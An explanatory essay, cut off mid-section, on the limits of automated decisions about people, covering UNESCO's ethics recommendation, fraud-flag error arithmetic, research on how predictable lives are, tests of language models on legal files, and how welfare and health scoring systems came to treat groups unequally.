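# The limits of automated decisions, social justice, and the case for human oversight of AI

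## The warning, and what counts as an automated decision

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to help officials and employees make them. Welfare agencies use it to calculate benefits and look for fraud, banks use it to grade loan applicants, and employers use it to screen job applications. In the United States, judges consult computed risk scores when they decide on bail and sentences. Canadian immigration officials have automated parts of their work since 2014. Its appeal is that software applies the same rule to every file and costs less than a caseworker.

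Critics reply that the software makes its own mistakes, that these mostly harm people who are already badly off, and that those harmed may find nobody accountable. They usually propose human oversight, meaning that people monitor, correct, stop or answer for an automated system. Both the concerns and the remedy appear in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The General Conference of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the text on 23 November 2021.

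### What UNESCO asks for

Only a few of the Recommendation's 141 paragraphs concern decisions about individual people. Most cover other matters, such as the environment, schooling and cultural heritage.

Paragraph 26 makes the strictest demand. Anyone who chooses an AI system should be able to show that the method suits a legitimate aim, respects human rights and has a rigorous scientific basis. Where the effects of a decision are "irreversible or difficult to reverse", or may concern life and death, UNESCO wants "final human determination". It doesn't list such decisions, and the test can be hard to apply. An agency that wrongly stops a benefit can pay the arrears later, but it can't undo an eviction that followed three months without rent money. For medicine, paragraph 123 says explicitly that people should always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment.

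Paragraphs 28 and 29 deal with fairness. UNESCO says that those who build and run AI systems should promote social justice and guard against discrimination of any kind, but much of paragraph 28 is about differences in access to the technology between town and country or between rich and poor states. Paragraph 29 covers unequal outcomes. In it, UNESCO calls for "all reasonable efforts" to avoid reinforcing discrimination, which is a modest standard, and for an effective remedy against biased algorithmic decisions, which it does not qualify in the same way.

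In paragraphs 35 and 36, UNESCO says states should make sure that it is always possible to trace ethical and legal responsibility, at any stage of a system's life, to a physical person or an existing legal entity such as a company or a ministry. It concludes that human oversight includes "inclusive public oversight" as well as oversight by an individual. This report calls it case-level oversight when a person reviews individual decisions, before or after they take effect, and institutional oversight when an agency, court, auditor or the public examines the system as a whole and can change or end its use.

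Paragraph 38 probably matters most to the people affected by a decision. They should learn when an algorithm has made or informed it. If the decision affects their rights and freedoms, they should also be able to see the reasons and put their case to "a designated staff member" with the power to correct it. Contestation is this process of learning of a decision, obtaining reasons and having someone reconsider it. Together, paragraphs 26 and 38 create two tiers. A human needs to make the final decision in a narrow class of grave cases, while in a much wider class a human needs only to be able to reopen the decision. In the wider class, much depends on whether the people affected come forward.

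The Recommendation is not law. UNESCO recommends that its member states apply it "on a voluntary basis", and nearly every demand in it is worded with "should". UNESCO's position is milder than a warning against "excessive reliance" on automated decisions, a phrase that does not occur in the text. Paragraph 36 allows people to rely on AI systems for efficacy, and even to cede control to them "in limited contexts", provided that humans make that choice and keep ultimate responsibility.

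UNESCO has since gone further for courts. Its guidelines for courts and tribunals contain 15 principles, with recommendations for court administrations and individual judges. They were officially launched on 4 December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025). Fortune (2024) had reported on a draft in August 2024, when UNESCO still hoped to finish that November. According to Marval's *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*, a law firm's summary for readers in Argentina, AI may support legal reasoning but should not replace it, and no automated system should have decisive influence over a ruling. This is stricter than "final human determination", because a judge who signs every ruling but always follows the computed score breaks the 2025 rule while satisfying the 2021 text, at least on paper.

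The guidelines are not binding either, although a strong majority of the judges and other court professionals in a UNESCO survey wanted mandatory rules. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*, which describes the survey, reports that many respondents already used AI tools and few had any formal training in their implications.

Other UN bodies took up the theme in 2026. In New Delhi on 20 February, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "meaningful human oversight in every high-stakes decision", including in justice, healthcare and credit, according to UN News' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026). Including credit goes further than paragraph 26, since a refused loan is not a matter of life and death and the bank can often reverse it. On 18 June, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights published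 a report that covers welfare administration, policing and border control. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the High Commissioner wants oversight bodies to secure a right to contest AI-assisted decisions, and states to keep AI out of such fields where they cannot effectively mitigate the risks. Binding rules also exist, chiefly in European law, and the International Labour Organization's new Convention 193 will oblige states that ratify it to give gig workers a review "with appropriate human involvement" of decisions such as suspension, as Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) explains.

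### Four techniques under one name

The phrase "automated decision" covers techniques that have little in common. In *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Frota (2026) distinguishes fixed legal formulas, predictive scores and machine learning. Language models, which he does not discuss, are a fourth technique. Luis Frota works on social protection at the International Labour Office but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

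A fixed legal formula involves no prediction. If the law grants a household 600 euros a month minus half its earnings, the software looks up the earnings and subtracts. Portugal's social security portal has calculators that let people apply the same legal formula as the administration and see in advance what the state owes them. Such a system can still go badly wrong because the law is harsh, a programmer misread it, or the records are out of date. But a claimant who has the rule and the records can find the mistake by doing the calculation by hand.

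A statistical score is an estimate made with a formula. Analysts study past cases to see which recorded facts went with which outcomes, then give each fact a weight. Many low- and middle-income countries use such scores to decide who is poor enough for aid. Officials there often cannot observe what a household earns, so they record proxies for it, such as the material of the roof or the number of people per room. A formula known as a proxy means test uses these to estimate the household's means. A specialist can read the formula and reproduce the result, but the household usually cannot, and may never see the formula. For example, Colombia did not disclose the parameters that Sisbén, its register for social programmes, used to estimate people's capacity to earn.

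In machine learning, a training procedure produces the formula, rather than a person. Developers choose a type of model and a set of past cases, and the procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, often very many of them, until its outputs fit the recorded outcomes. The resulting model can reflect patterns that no analyst thought to look for, and it is often more accurate. Frota cites research from Togo and Indonesia in which machine learning did better than the classical proxy means test. However, the logic behind one household's result exists only as the model's internal numbers. Frota writes that these parameters "cannot technically be observed at all", which is too strong, because whoever holds the model can print them all. But a claimant could not learn from the printout why she lost her benefit, which would make it harder to appeal.

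A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, needs no training on past benefit cases. An official can give it the file and the rules as ordinary text and ask for a judgement, and the model returns an answer and a paragraph of reasons. Marval reports a warning from UNESCO's court guidelines that such models combine linguistic data by probability and do not understand what a case means in law. That description of current models is open to dispute, but there are reasons for caution even if it is wrong. Nobody has fixed in advance which outcome the model estimates, and the same facts in different words may produce a different answer. The reasons read like a caseworker's but may not reflect what in the file determined the result. The agency also cannot know how often the model errs unless it tests the model on cases whose right answer it knows.

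These differences matter most to someone who wants to contest a decision. Frota advises classifying the system first, because each technique fails differently and calls for a different challenge: demanding publication of the formula, requesting disclosure of error rates, seeking an audit of the training data, or disputing the law that the software applies.

### Where the person comes in

Any of the four can run with or without a person making the final decision, and in theory the distinction is clear. In a solely automated decision, no person is meaningfully involved before the decision takes effect. In decision support, the software gives a score or a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision.

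In an office, a caseworker may remain "in the loop", as Frota points out, and still lack the authority, time, information or incentive to challenge what the model recommends. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, engaged with more than 30 employers and concluded in March 2026 that most organisations did not recognise that they were making solely automated decisions. So it makes sense to use "automated decision" broadly, for any decision about a person that software makes, or shapes so strongly that its output usually determines the outcome. This includes decisions in which a caseworker follows a score nearly every time, however they are described in the procedure manual.

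Frota argues that predictions may inform a decision about what benefits someone is entitled to, but must never be the decision itself. Predictions are probabilistic, so some errors are built in.

### Errors in a benefits office

Imagine a welfare agency with 10,000 claimants that wants software to find fraud. It has records of past investigations, including which ones found an overpayment, but no list of everyone who ever cheated. Developers therefore train the system to predict whether an investigator recorded an overpayment. This measurable outcome is called the target. It differs from fraud because some overpayments were honest mistakes, and investigators could find overpayments only where they had looked.

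If we set that problem aside, we can assume the target is perfect. Of the 10,000 claimants, 200 are committing fraud, so the base rate, which is the proportion of a group in which the predicted outcome occurs, is 2%. The software gives each claimant a score from 0 to 100, and the agency picks a threshold score at which it flags a claimant and suspends payment. A false positive is an honest claimant who is flagged, and a false negative is a fraudulent claimant who is not. In this example, a threshold of 70 flags 80% of the fraudulent claimants and 5% of the honest ones, while a threshold of 90 flags 50% and 1%, respectively.

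| Threshold | Fraudulent, flagged | Fraudulent, missed (false negatives) | Honest, flagged (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 160 | 40 | 490 |
| 90 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

At the threshold of 70 the agency suspends 650 people, and 490 of them, about three in four, have done nothing wrong. Most of the suspensions are wrong because fraud is rare. The 5% error rate applies to 9,800 honest people, while only 200 claimants are committing fraud. If one claimant in ten were committing fraud, the software would flag 800 fraudulent claimants and 450 honest ones at the same error rates, and most of the suspensions would be correct.

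Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. With the threshold at 70, the software classifies 94.7% of claimants correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would classify 98% correctly.

Moving the threshold to 90 spares almost 400 honest people but misses another 60 fraudulent ones. Unless the scores separate the two groups completely, which does not happen in practice, any threshold trades one kind of error against the other. Someone has to decide how many wrongly suspended families are acceptable to prevent one undetected fraud, because the data cannot determine that number.

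The type of error that hurts claimants depends on what the software looks for. In fraud detection, it is the false positive. A proxy means test looks for poor households, so it harms claimants through false negatives, the poor families it misses. Frota, citing work by Kidd and Athias, reports that these exclusion errors can exceed 70%. More accurate models would reduce these errors but leave some of the causes in place: data go out of date, incomes move back and forth across the poverty line, and many families just above the threshold are hardly better off than those just below it. For this reason, Frota objects to the name "precision targeting".

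### The argument for human oversight

Behind the UN texts lies an argument that their drafters never set out in full. It has four premises.

1. Automated decisions err, or treat people unequally, in ways that matter.
2. The harm falls mostly on people who are already disadvantaged.
3. A person with authority can detect the error or the unfairness and correct it.
4. Responsibility for a decision must rest with people.

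The conclusion is that automated decisions about people need human oversight.

Nobody disputes that automated decisions err, but the words "in ways that matter" make premise 1 difficult because caseworkers and judges err too. If software makes fewer or milder mistakes than the people it replaces, its mistakes don't justify bringing those people back. The premise therefore needs either a comparison with human decisions or a reason to think an automated error is worse than a human one. One possible reason is scale, since a faulty formula harms everyone who applies, while a prejudiced caseworker harms only her own clients. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary, the High Commissioner's report gives another reason, which is that routine automation makes errors progressively harder to detect and correct.

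Premise 2 has plenty of official support. UNESCO's booklet about the Recommendation states that the risks of AI have already begun to compound existing inequalities and further harm marginalised groups. In 2019 Philip Alston, then UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned that governments used automated welfare systems to "surveil, target, harass, and punish beneficiaries", as Human Rights Watch reported. Part of the premise is true almost by definition, because governments run poverty tests and benefit checks on poor people, so the errors of those systems fall on poor people. The more interesting claim is that among people who face the same system, the disadvantaged suffer more of the errors or have a harder time recovering from them. That claim needs evidence for each system. Even where it holds, it shows how much is at stake but doesn't settle whether a human reviewer would help.

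Premise 3, that a reviewer would help, is an empirical claim about people, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. UNESCO assumes it in paragraph 38, which describes a staff member able to review and correct the decision. Yet in paragraph 51 UNESCO asks governments, companies and civil society to investigate how AI recommendations affect people's autonomy in making decisions, so the drafters seem not to have thought the matter settled. The premise is also in tension with the High Commissioner's point about errors that are hard to detect. If automated errors are grave for that reason, a reviewer will have trouble detecting them too.

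Human review is also limited when it covers only the files the software flags. In the imaginary welfare office, a caseworker with enough time and skill could clear all 490 honest claimants among the 650 flagged files, but she would never see the files of the 40 fraudulent claimants the software missed. Such misses cost the treasury some money in fraud control, but in a poverty test they are families wrongly denied help, and a reviewer will learn of them only if they complain or somebody samples the refusals.

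Premise 4, by contrast, is a moral and legal claim, so no experiment on caseworkers could refute it. UNESCO holds to it firmly. Paragraph 68 rules out legal personality for AI systems, which a company or ministry could otherwise use to shift blame onto them. But responsibility does not require anyone to review individual files. A minister can answer for a benefits formula without opening any, just as she answers for a tax table. Premise 4 alone therefore supports institutional oversight. Justifying human review of every case also requires premise 3, and if the reviewer cannot spot the errors, the review may only provide someone to blame for them.

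## What a prediction can and cannot decide about one person

A fraud score summarises how often investigators found overpayments among claimants with similar records. An agency uses it to decide about one claimant, who may differ from the others in ways nobody recorded. Much of the dispute over automated decisions is about when an agency may use a score this way.

### From a group to a person

Suppose the imaginary welfare office grows to 100,000 claimants, with the base rate still at 2% and the threshold still at 70. The software now flags 1,600 of the 2,000 fraudsters and 4,900 of the 98,000 honest people, so about three in four flags are still wrong. The size of the office makes no difference to this proportion, which follows from Bayes' rule:

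share of flags that are correct = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (2%), s is the share of fraud that the software catches (80%), and f is the share of honest people it flags (5%). With the office's figures, about 25% of flags are correct (0.016 ÷ 0.065). At the same catch rate, the developers would need to cut false positives from 5% of honest claimants to 1.6% for half the flags to be correct, and to below 0.1% for 95% to be correct.

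A caseworker who knows only that a claimant was flagged can put the chance that she is cheating at 25%. More information can change that figure. If 1,300 of the 6,500 flagged people are self-employed, with earnings that vary from month to month, and only 65 of them are cheating, the rate is 5% for self-employed claimants and about 30% for the other flagged claimants. Both rates are correct for their groups, but the claimant herself has either cheated or not. Further details would put her in a smaller group with yet another rate, until the group had too few past cases to calculate a reliable one.

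The agency's next step determines whether a 25% chance of fraud is enough to justify it. That chance is twelve times the rate in the whole caseload, which is a good reason to look at these files first. An honest claimant may need an hour to answer a letter asking for payslips, but she may lose her flat if the agency suspends her payments. If the agency thinks that suspending an honest person is nine times as bad as paying a fraudster for another month, it should suspend only when the probability of fraud exceeds 90%. That ratio, like the choice of threshold, is a judgement about harm.

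The same arithmetic appears in real data. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest to predict which Dutch residents would have a child within three years. In the population registers, 15% did. The best model for the registers correctly identified 64% of the people who had a child and 91% of those who did not, but only 55% of the people it predicted would have a child had one.

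### How predictable lives are

Better software would produce fewer false alarms, and researchers have tried to find out how much better it can get. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known attempt, the Fragile Families Challenge. It used data from a long-running American study of children born in large cities around 2000, with interviews at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. Before outside researchers could see the age-15 results, the organisers gave contestants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, and the age-15 outcomes for half of them. Contestants had to predict six outcomes for the other half: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, eviction, and whether the main caregiver lost a job or took job training.

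The organisers scored valid entries from 160 teams on families whose outcomes no team had seen, using R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables, three about the mother at the child's birth and one earlier measure of the outcome, did almost as well as the winning entries and better than many of the others.

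In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) studied the same families again, using 484 outcomes and up to 15,160 models for each, to check whether the original six outcomes had been an unlucky choice. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, including household income (0.53) and the child's height (about 0.6). But the median gain over a model with a single variable was only 0.01.

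Newer methods and bigger datasets have not made much difference so far either. In the Dutch contest, teams could train models on register data for about four million people. Sivak and colleagues compared the entries on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of births a model correctly predicts with the share of its positive predictions that are right. A language model fine-tuned on life histories scored 0.57, and ordinary decision trees scored 0.59. Adding training cases beyond about 100,000 brought only marginal gains.

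Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, looked for the reason by interviewing 40 of the American families. They start from a standard identity:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among people whose records are identical. Any model must give them all the same prediction, so it will be wrong about most of them. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for those people. A better algorithm or more training cases can reduce only learning error. To reduce irreducible error, researchers have to change the task by collecting different facts, forecasting over a shorter period or picking another outcome.

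The interviews gave examples of what the records lacked. Bella, a happy child in a stable family, dropped out of high school after her father died. Charles did well in online schooling when he worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. By the term whose grades the algorithms were predicting, he had moved to the basement and was playing video games. The best algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, and he reported 1.75. The death of Bella's father and Charles's move to the basement both happened after age 9, so no questionnaire at that age could have recorded them.

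These results apply to some automated decisions more than others. A child-protection score forecasts years of family life, much as the contest did. A fraud flag concerns whether the claimant has already done something, which an investigator can check. Salganik and colleagues claim only to have measured predictability in one setting.

A low R² also doesn't make a ranking useless. Suppose 6% of families will face eviction, and a model flags a tenth of all families as high-risk. Of the flagged families, 24% will face eviction, compared with 4% of the rest. The model's R² is only about 0.06, yet a city that can afford to help one family in ten would reach 40% of those facing eviction by following the model, and 10% by choosing at random. If a landlord used the same list to turn tenants away, 76% of the families he rejected would not have faced eviction.

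### Seven objections to deciding by prediction

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes the most systematic case against such uses. It defines predictive optimization as machine learning that predicts a future outcome for individuals and so determines how an institution treats them. The definition excludes fixed legal formulas and software that imitates past human decisions. The paper examines eight systems, covering bail, child protection, hiring, student dropout, credit, suicide, medical risk and life insurance, and raises seven objections.

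Wang and colleagues first argue that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A university may correctly predict that two students will drop out, but tutoring will help the one who is failing and not the one who is moving to another city. The decision may also change the outcome, for instance if high bail makes a defendant more likely to reoffend. Kleinberg and co-authors had argued that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast because umbrellas don't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real policy problem of this kind.

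The second objection is that these tools predict a stand-in for the outcome that agencies care about. Nobody can observe all crime, so developers of bail scores predict re-arrest, which depends partly on where the police patrol. Pennsylvania's Allegheny County wants to know which children are at risk of maltreatment, but its tool predicts foster placement or repeated referrals within two years. Social scientists use stand-ins too, but they draw conclusions about averages, while an agency acts on each family's score.

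Agencies also use models trained on data from other places. The Public Safety Assessment, a bail score, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its thresholds lead to too much detention. By Bayes' rule, if fraud in the imaginary office fell from 2% to 0.2% and the software stayed the same, only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

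The fourth objection is that prediction has limits, and developers' own figures can be misleading. Epic, an American health technology company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It advertised an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but independent researchers later measured 0.63. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who doesn't, so a coin toss scores 0.5. The fifth objection is that no technical fix can equalise every kind of error between groups whose base rates differ.

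The remaining two problems are about how people respond to predictions. To contest a prediction, a person needs her data, an explanation and somebody to review the case, and providing these takes up staff time that the software was supposed to save. None of the eight systems seemed to offer enough of these. People also adapt to scores, and those who know how a score works gain most. A proposed score for allocating donor kidneys favoured patients who were expected to live longest after a transplant. It would have weakened patients' incentive to follow doctors' advice to look after failing kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of getting a transplant.

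Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before anyone uses it, instead of critics having to prove harm afterwards. This is reasonable for high-stakes uses, but the evidence is uneven. All seven entries for the life-insurance tool in their table rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. They also judge the systems mainly against developers' promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and in the abstract of the published version (2024) they say that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms". A system can fail in that sense and still do better than the officials it replaced. Judges deciding on bail also guess at future crime, learn mostly about arrests, and may be influenced by hunches that defendants cannot inspect.

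"Against Predictive Optimization" concedes that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. The alternatives it suggests include simple public categories and a lottery among all applicants who meet a minimum standard. An institution that uses a lottery openly admits that nobody can tell which of the qualified applicants will succeed. A lottery would suit university admissions better than bail decisions.

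### A case no rule foresaw

All seven objections would lose force if predictions became good enough, but Binns (2022) makes a different argument in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*. He distinguishes individual justice from consistency and non-discrimination. Individual justice requires assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases, and he argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. The idea dates back to Aristotle, who thought that general terms could not correctly capture some matters of human conduct.

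Imagine that the welfare office stops payments to anyone with more than 6,000 euros in the bank. A claimant's neighbour dies, and the other neighbours collect 9,000 euros for his widow. She has no bank account, so the money goes into the claimant's, and the software stops the claimant's benefit. More accurate data wouldn't help, because the balance is already correct. A fraud score might make things worse, since a sudden large sum looks like hidden earnings. But the limit exists so that people live on their own money first, and this money belongs to the widow. A caseworker who asked about it would see that the limit shouldn't apply.

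This partly supports Binns. The caseworker has to ask about the money, because the file shows only a balance, and she needs the power to set the limit aside. Even then, she believes the claimant partly because forty small deposits from neighbours don't look like wages, which is a generalisation from other cases. Her reason, that money held for somebody else isn't savings, also applies to the next claimant in the same position, and refusing him would be favouritism. So a caseworker can't avoid generalising altogether, but she can consider a fact that the people who wrote the rule didn't expect and ask whether the rule still serves its purpose.

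*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites findings that simple decision trees with a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. This suggests that officials give cases individual attention less often than the ideal implies. It doesn't prove that judges ignore unusual facts, because if 2% of cases were exceptional, a tree could miss all of them and still fit the other 98%. Binns himself worries that individual attention is distributed unevenly. If caseworkers look closely only at the files of people who write persuasive letters, individual justice gives articulate people another advantage.

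Noticing the funeral money may also no longer require a human. A fixed formula or a score with a fixed list of variables cannot account for it, but a language model can read the claimant's letter and might well recommend restoring her benefit.

### Where software does better

The strongest evidence for replacing human decision-makers comes from bail. Lundberg and colleagues report a study of New York decisions in which Kleinberg and co-authors estimated that replacing judges with a machine learning model could cut pre-trial detention by 40%, with no increase in crime and smaller racial disparities. If that estimate is even roughly right, insisting on human decisions keeps many people in jail without improving safety.

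The estimate compares detention and crime when judges decide and when software decides. Researchers cannot observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they must infer it from similar defendants whom judges let go. If judges noticed something in court that is missing from the records, this inference will make the software look better than it is. The comparison also omits whether defendants got a hearing or were given reasons they could answer, and it applies to software that replaces judges rather than software that gives them advice they may ignore.

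Some bail scores have no such advantage. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which COMPAS, a commercial score used by American courts, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A model with two variables did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had 137.

In Togo, Aiken and co-authors used mobile phone data to target aid. They compared this way of ranking households with other targeting methods, and did not measure how well a social worker would have done by visiting each home. The comparison is still relevant because a government short of time and money may have no social workers to send. But a household without a phone has no phone records, and greater accuracy on average is little help to a family missing from the data.

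The newest comparisons test language models on legal files. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that earlier researchers had put to 61 US federal judges. A passenger had been badly hurt in a car accident, and the court had to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which capped her damages, or Nebraska law, which did not. In some versions the court had to follow a strict rule, the law of the place of the accident. In others it followed a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers also varied which party deserved more sympathy. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in every case, compared with 52% for the judges, and sympathy did not sway either the model or the judges.

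The experiment measured agreement with an answer that its designers had fixed in advance. Posner and Saran point out that under the looser standard, a judge who departs from that answer may be using the discretion the law gives her. Legal realists hold that judges also depart from formal law for moral and policy reasons, and that these departures help the law develop and keep public acceptance. If so, a model that never departs from formal law might be a worse judge. This defence of the judges is limited, because a result of 52% in a choice between two states is close to what tossing a coin would give, and Posner and Saran remark that the judges' rulings seemed rather random.

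The judges and GPT-5 also worked from findings of fact written by a fictional earlier judge. Benefits offices usually have to establish the facts themselves. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used training materials from Colorado's labour department to write unemployment claims, some of which lacked a fact that the law requires. In one example, a worker quits after a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour, and the adjudicator must establish, among other things, whether the worker objected to the cut. On claims with too little information, four leading AI platforms were right only 15% of the time on average. They usually approved or refused the claim when they should have asked for more facts.

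Telling the models to hold back made them withhold decisions in clear cases too. The researchers then required the models to make a checklist of what the law demands, compare each item with the facts, and decide only if nothing was missing. Overall accuracy rose to 89%, a large improvement, but the researchers knew which facts they had removed. In a real office, the missing fact may be one that no checklist mentions, such as who owned the funeral money.

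Agencies are going ahead before researchers have settled these questions. Nevada planned a tool to draft unemployment rulings from hearing transcripts and evidence, which was meant to cut the work from three hours to five minutes, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025). A human referee would review and sign each ruling.

### What better models would change

A right to a human decision may leave people with worse decisions if software decides more accurately. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, describes the growing legal support for such a right in Europe and the United States. He examines the possible justifications for it and finds none of them adequate, as The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* explains. He proposes a right to better decisions instead, whether humans or machines make them. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human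 Decision*, considers motives for the European version ranging from accuracy to individual dignity and similarly concludes that the right "has failed on all counts", but he wants additional or alternative legal mechanisms that foster human agency.

How widely Huq's argument applies depends on which limits of automated decisions shrink as models improve. Error rates on legal files clearly can fall. In Posner and Saran's experiment, the older models without step-by-step reasoning did slightly worse than the judges, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 made no errors. As recently as 2025, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* reported that three models scored only 70 to 74 points on a Polish appeal-board exam whose examiners expected more than 90%. An objection to automated decisions that relies on models misreading the law is therefore likely to weaken over time.

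Unpredictable lives are a harder problem, since a better model cannot use a fact that nobody has recorded. Asking people directly may help more than improving the model. In the Dutch contest, a model that used only whether and when people intended to have a child reached an F1 of 0.64 on the survey data. When Sivak and colleagues tested the best survey model and the best register model on the same people, the survey model made smaller errors, although it was trained on about a thousand people instead of millions. Sivak and colleagues also simulated chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception, and estimated that it alone would limit even an ideal model to an F1 between 0.88 and 0.96 on the register data.

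Making a model more accurate doesn't fix a badly chosen target. A more accurate model of re-arrest will more closely reproduce the effects of police patrols on who gets arrested, and it will score better on every test that uses re-arrest as the right answer. Someone has to decide whether bail should depend on the risk of any arrest, of violence or of missing a court date. That decision depends on what bail is for, which can't be determined from the records of past defendants.

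The authority to decide doesn't come from accuracy either. If a judge applies the wrong state's law, her ruling still binds the parties unless a higher court reverses it. GPT-5's correct answers had no legal force. A legislature could give software the authority to decide, and few people would object if it did so for routine calculations. It would then have to say who may set the result aside in a case like the funeral money.

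Huq's alternative is also weaker in practice because a claimant would find it harder to check. She can find out fairly easily whether a person decided her case, but to know whether she got the better decision, she would need the error rates of both the software and the caseworkers, measured against a target that she and the agency both accept.

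## How automated decisions come to treat groups unequally

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. In the imaginary welfare office with 10,000 claimants, the software flags 5% of the honest ones, or 490 people. If a fifth of the honest claimants are immigrants, the software could be flagging 13% of them and only 3% of the other honest claimants. About 255 of the 490 false positives would be immigrants, and nobody would notice unless the agency counted them separately.

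### Direct discrimination and disparate impact

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as sex or ethnicity. The Fraud Scorecard, which Amsterdam and Leiden once used to assess welfare applicants, is an example because gender was one of its risk factors, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Disparate impact, which European law calls indirect discrimination, occurs when a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages one group more than another. A rule that flags everyone who has moved three times in a year doesn't mention ethnicity, but it will flag refugees in temporary housing more often than homeowners. Courts may still accept such a rule if the organisation has a legitimate need for it and no less harmful alternative.

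Developers can prevent the most obvious kind of direct discrimination by deleting sex and ethnicity from the data, but disparate impact can continue. The deletion may even hide it, because nobody can compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which. Disparate impact usually arises from a badly chosen target, proxies for protected traits, faulty records or a feedback loop, and one system can have several of these problems at once.

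### Health spending instead of illness

American health systems use software to find patients with complex illnesses for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with their medical records and costs.

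The software predicted each patient's medical spending in the following year without using race, and it was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the score where patients entered the programme automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers such as transport, work and childcare, as well as patients' mistrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudices. Because the software predicted spending accurately, it ranked Black patients below White patients who were equally ill.

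Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients from the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients on the list from 17.7% to 46.5%. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias (Becker's Hospital Review, *Common healthcare algorithm biased reduces care for black patients*).

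The developers had reasons to predict spending. The programme was meant partly to save money, and insurance claims record costs precisely, whereas no single number measures health. To test other targets, the researchers trained new models in the same way on the same patients. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% when the target was total spending, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the spending model. That loss of accuracy seems modest if the programme exists to help sick people.

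A doctor who checked a single file would have found nothing wrong with the cost forecast, because the bias shows only when someone compares many patients. The doctors who made the final enrolment decisions corrected only a small part of it.

### Proxies and faulty records

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients for fraud risk and investigated those with the highest scores, according to *rotterdam risk score*, a web page about the system. The inputs included people's mental health history, relationships and languages, according to *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code, the model and its training data.

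Skill in Dutch is a proxy for ethnicity because most people who speak the language badly are immigrants. It may also predict mistakes, since people who don't fully understand a form are more likely to fill it in wrongly. But any extra risk points for poor Dutch also go to immigrants who filled in the form correctly. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes write in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the system's biases fell disproportionately on migrant mothers in deprived areas. They argue that the city could have identified these biases before launch by examining the categories in its data and their history in the Dutch welfare system.

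Removing obvious proxies may not be enough, because other variables carry some of the same information. Amsterdam left nationality and postcodes out of a later fraud model, Smart Check. Its first version was still nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

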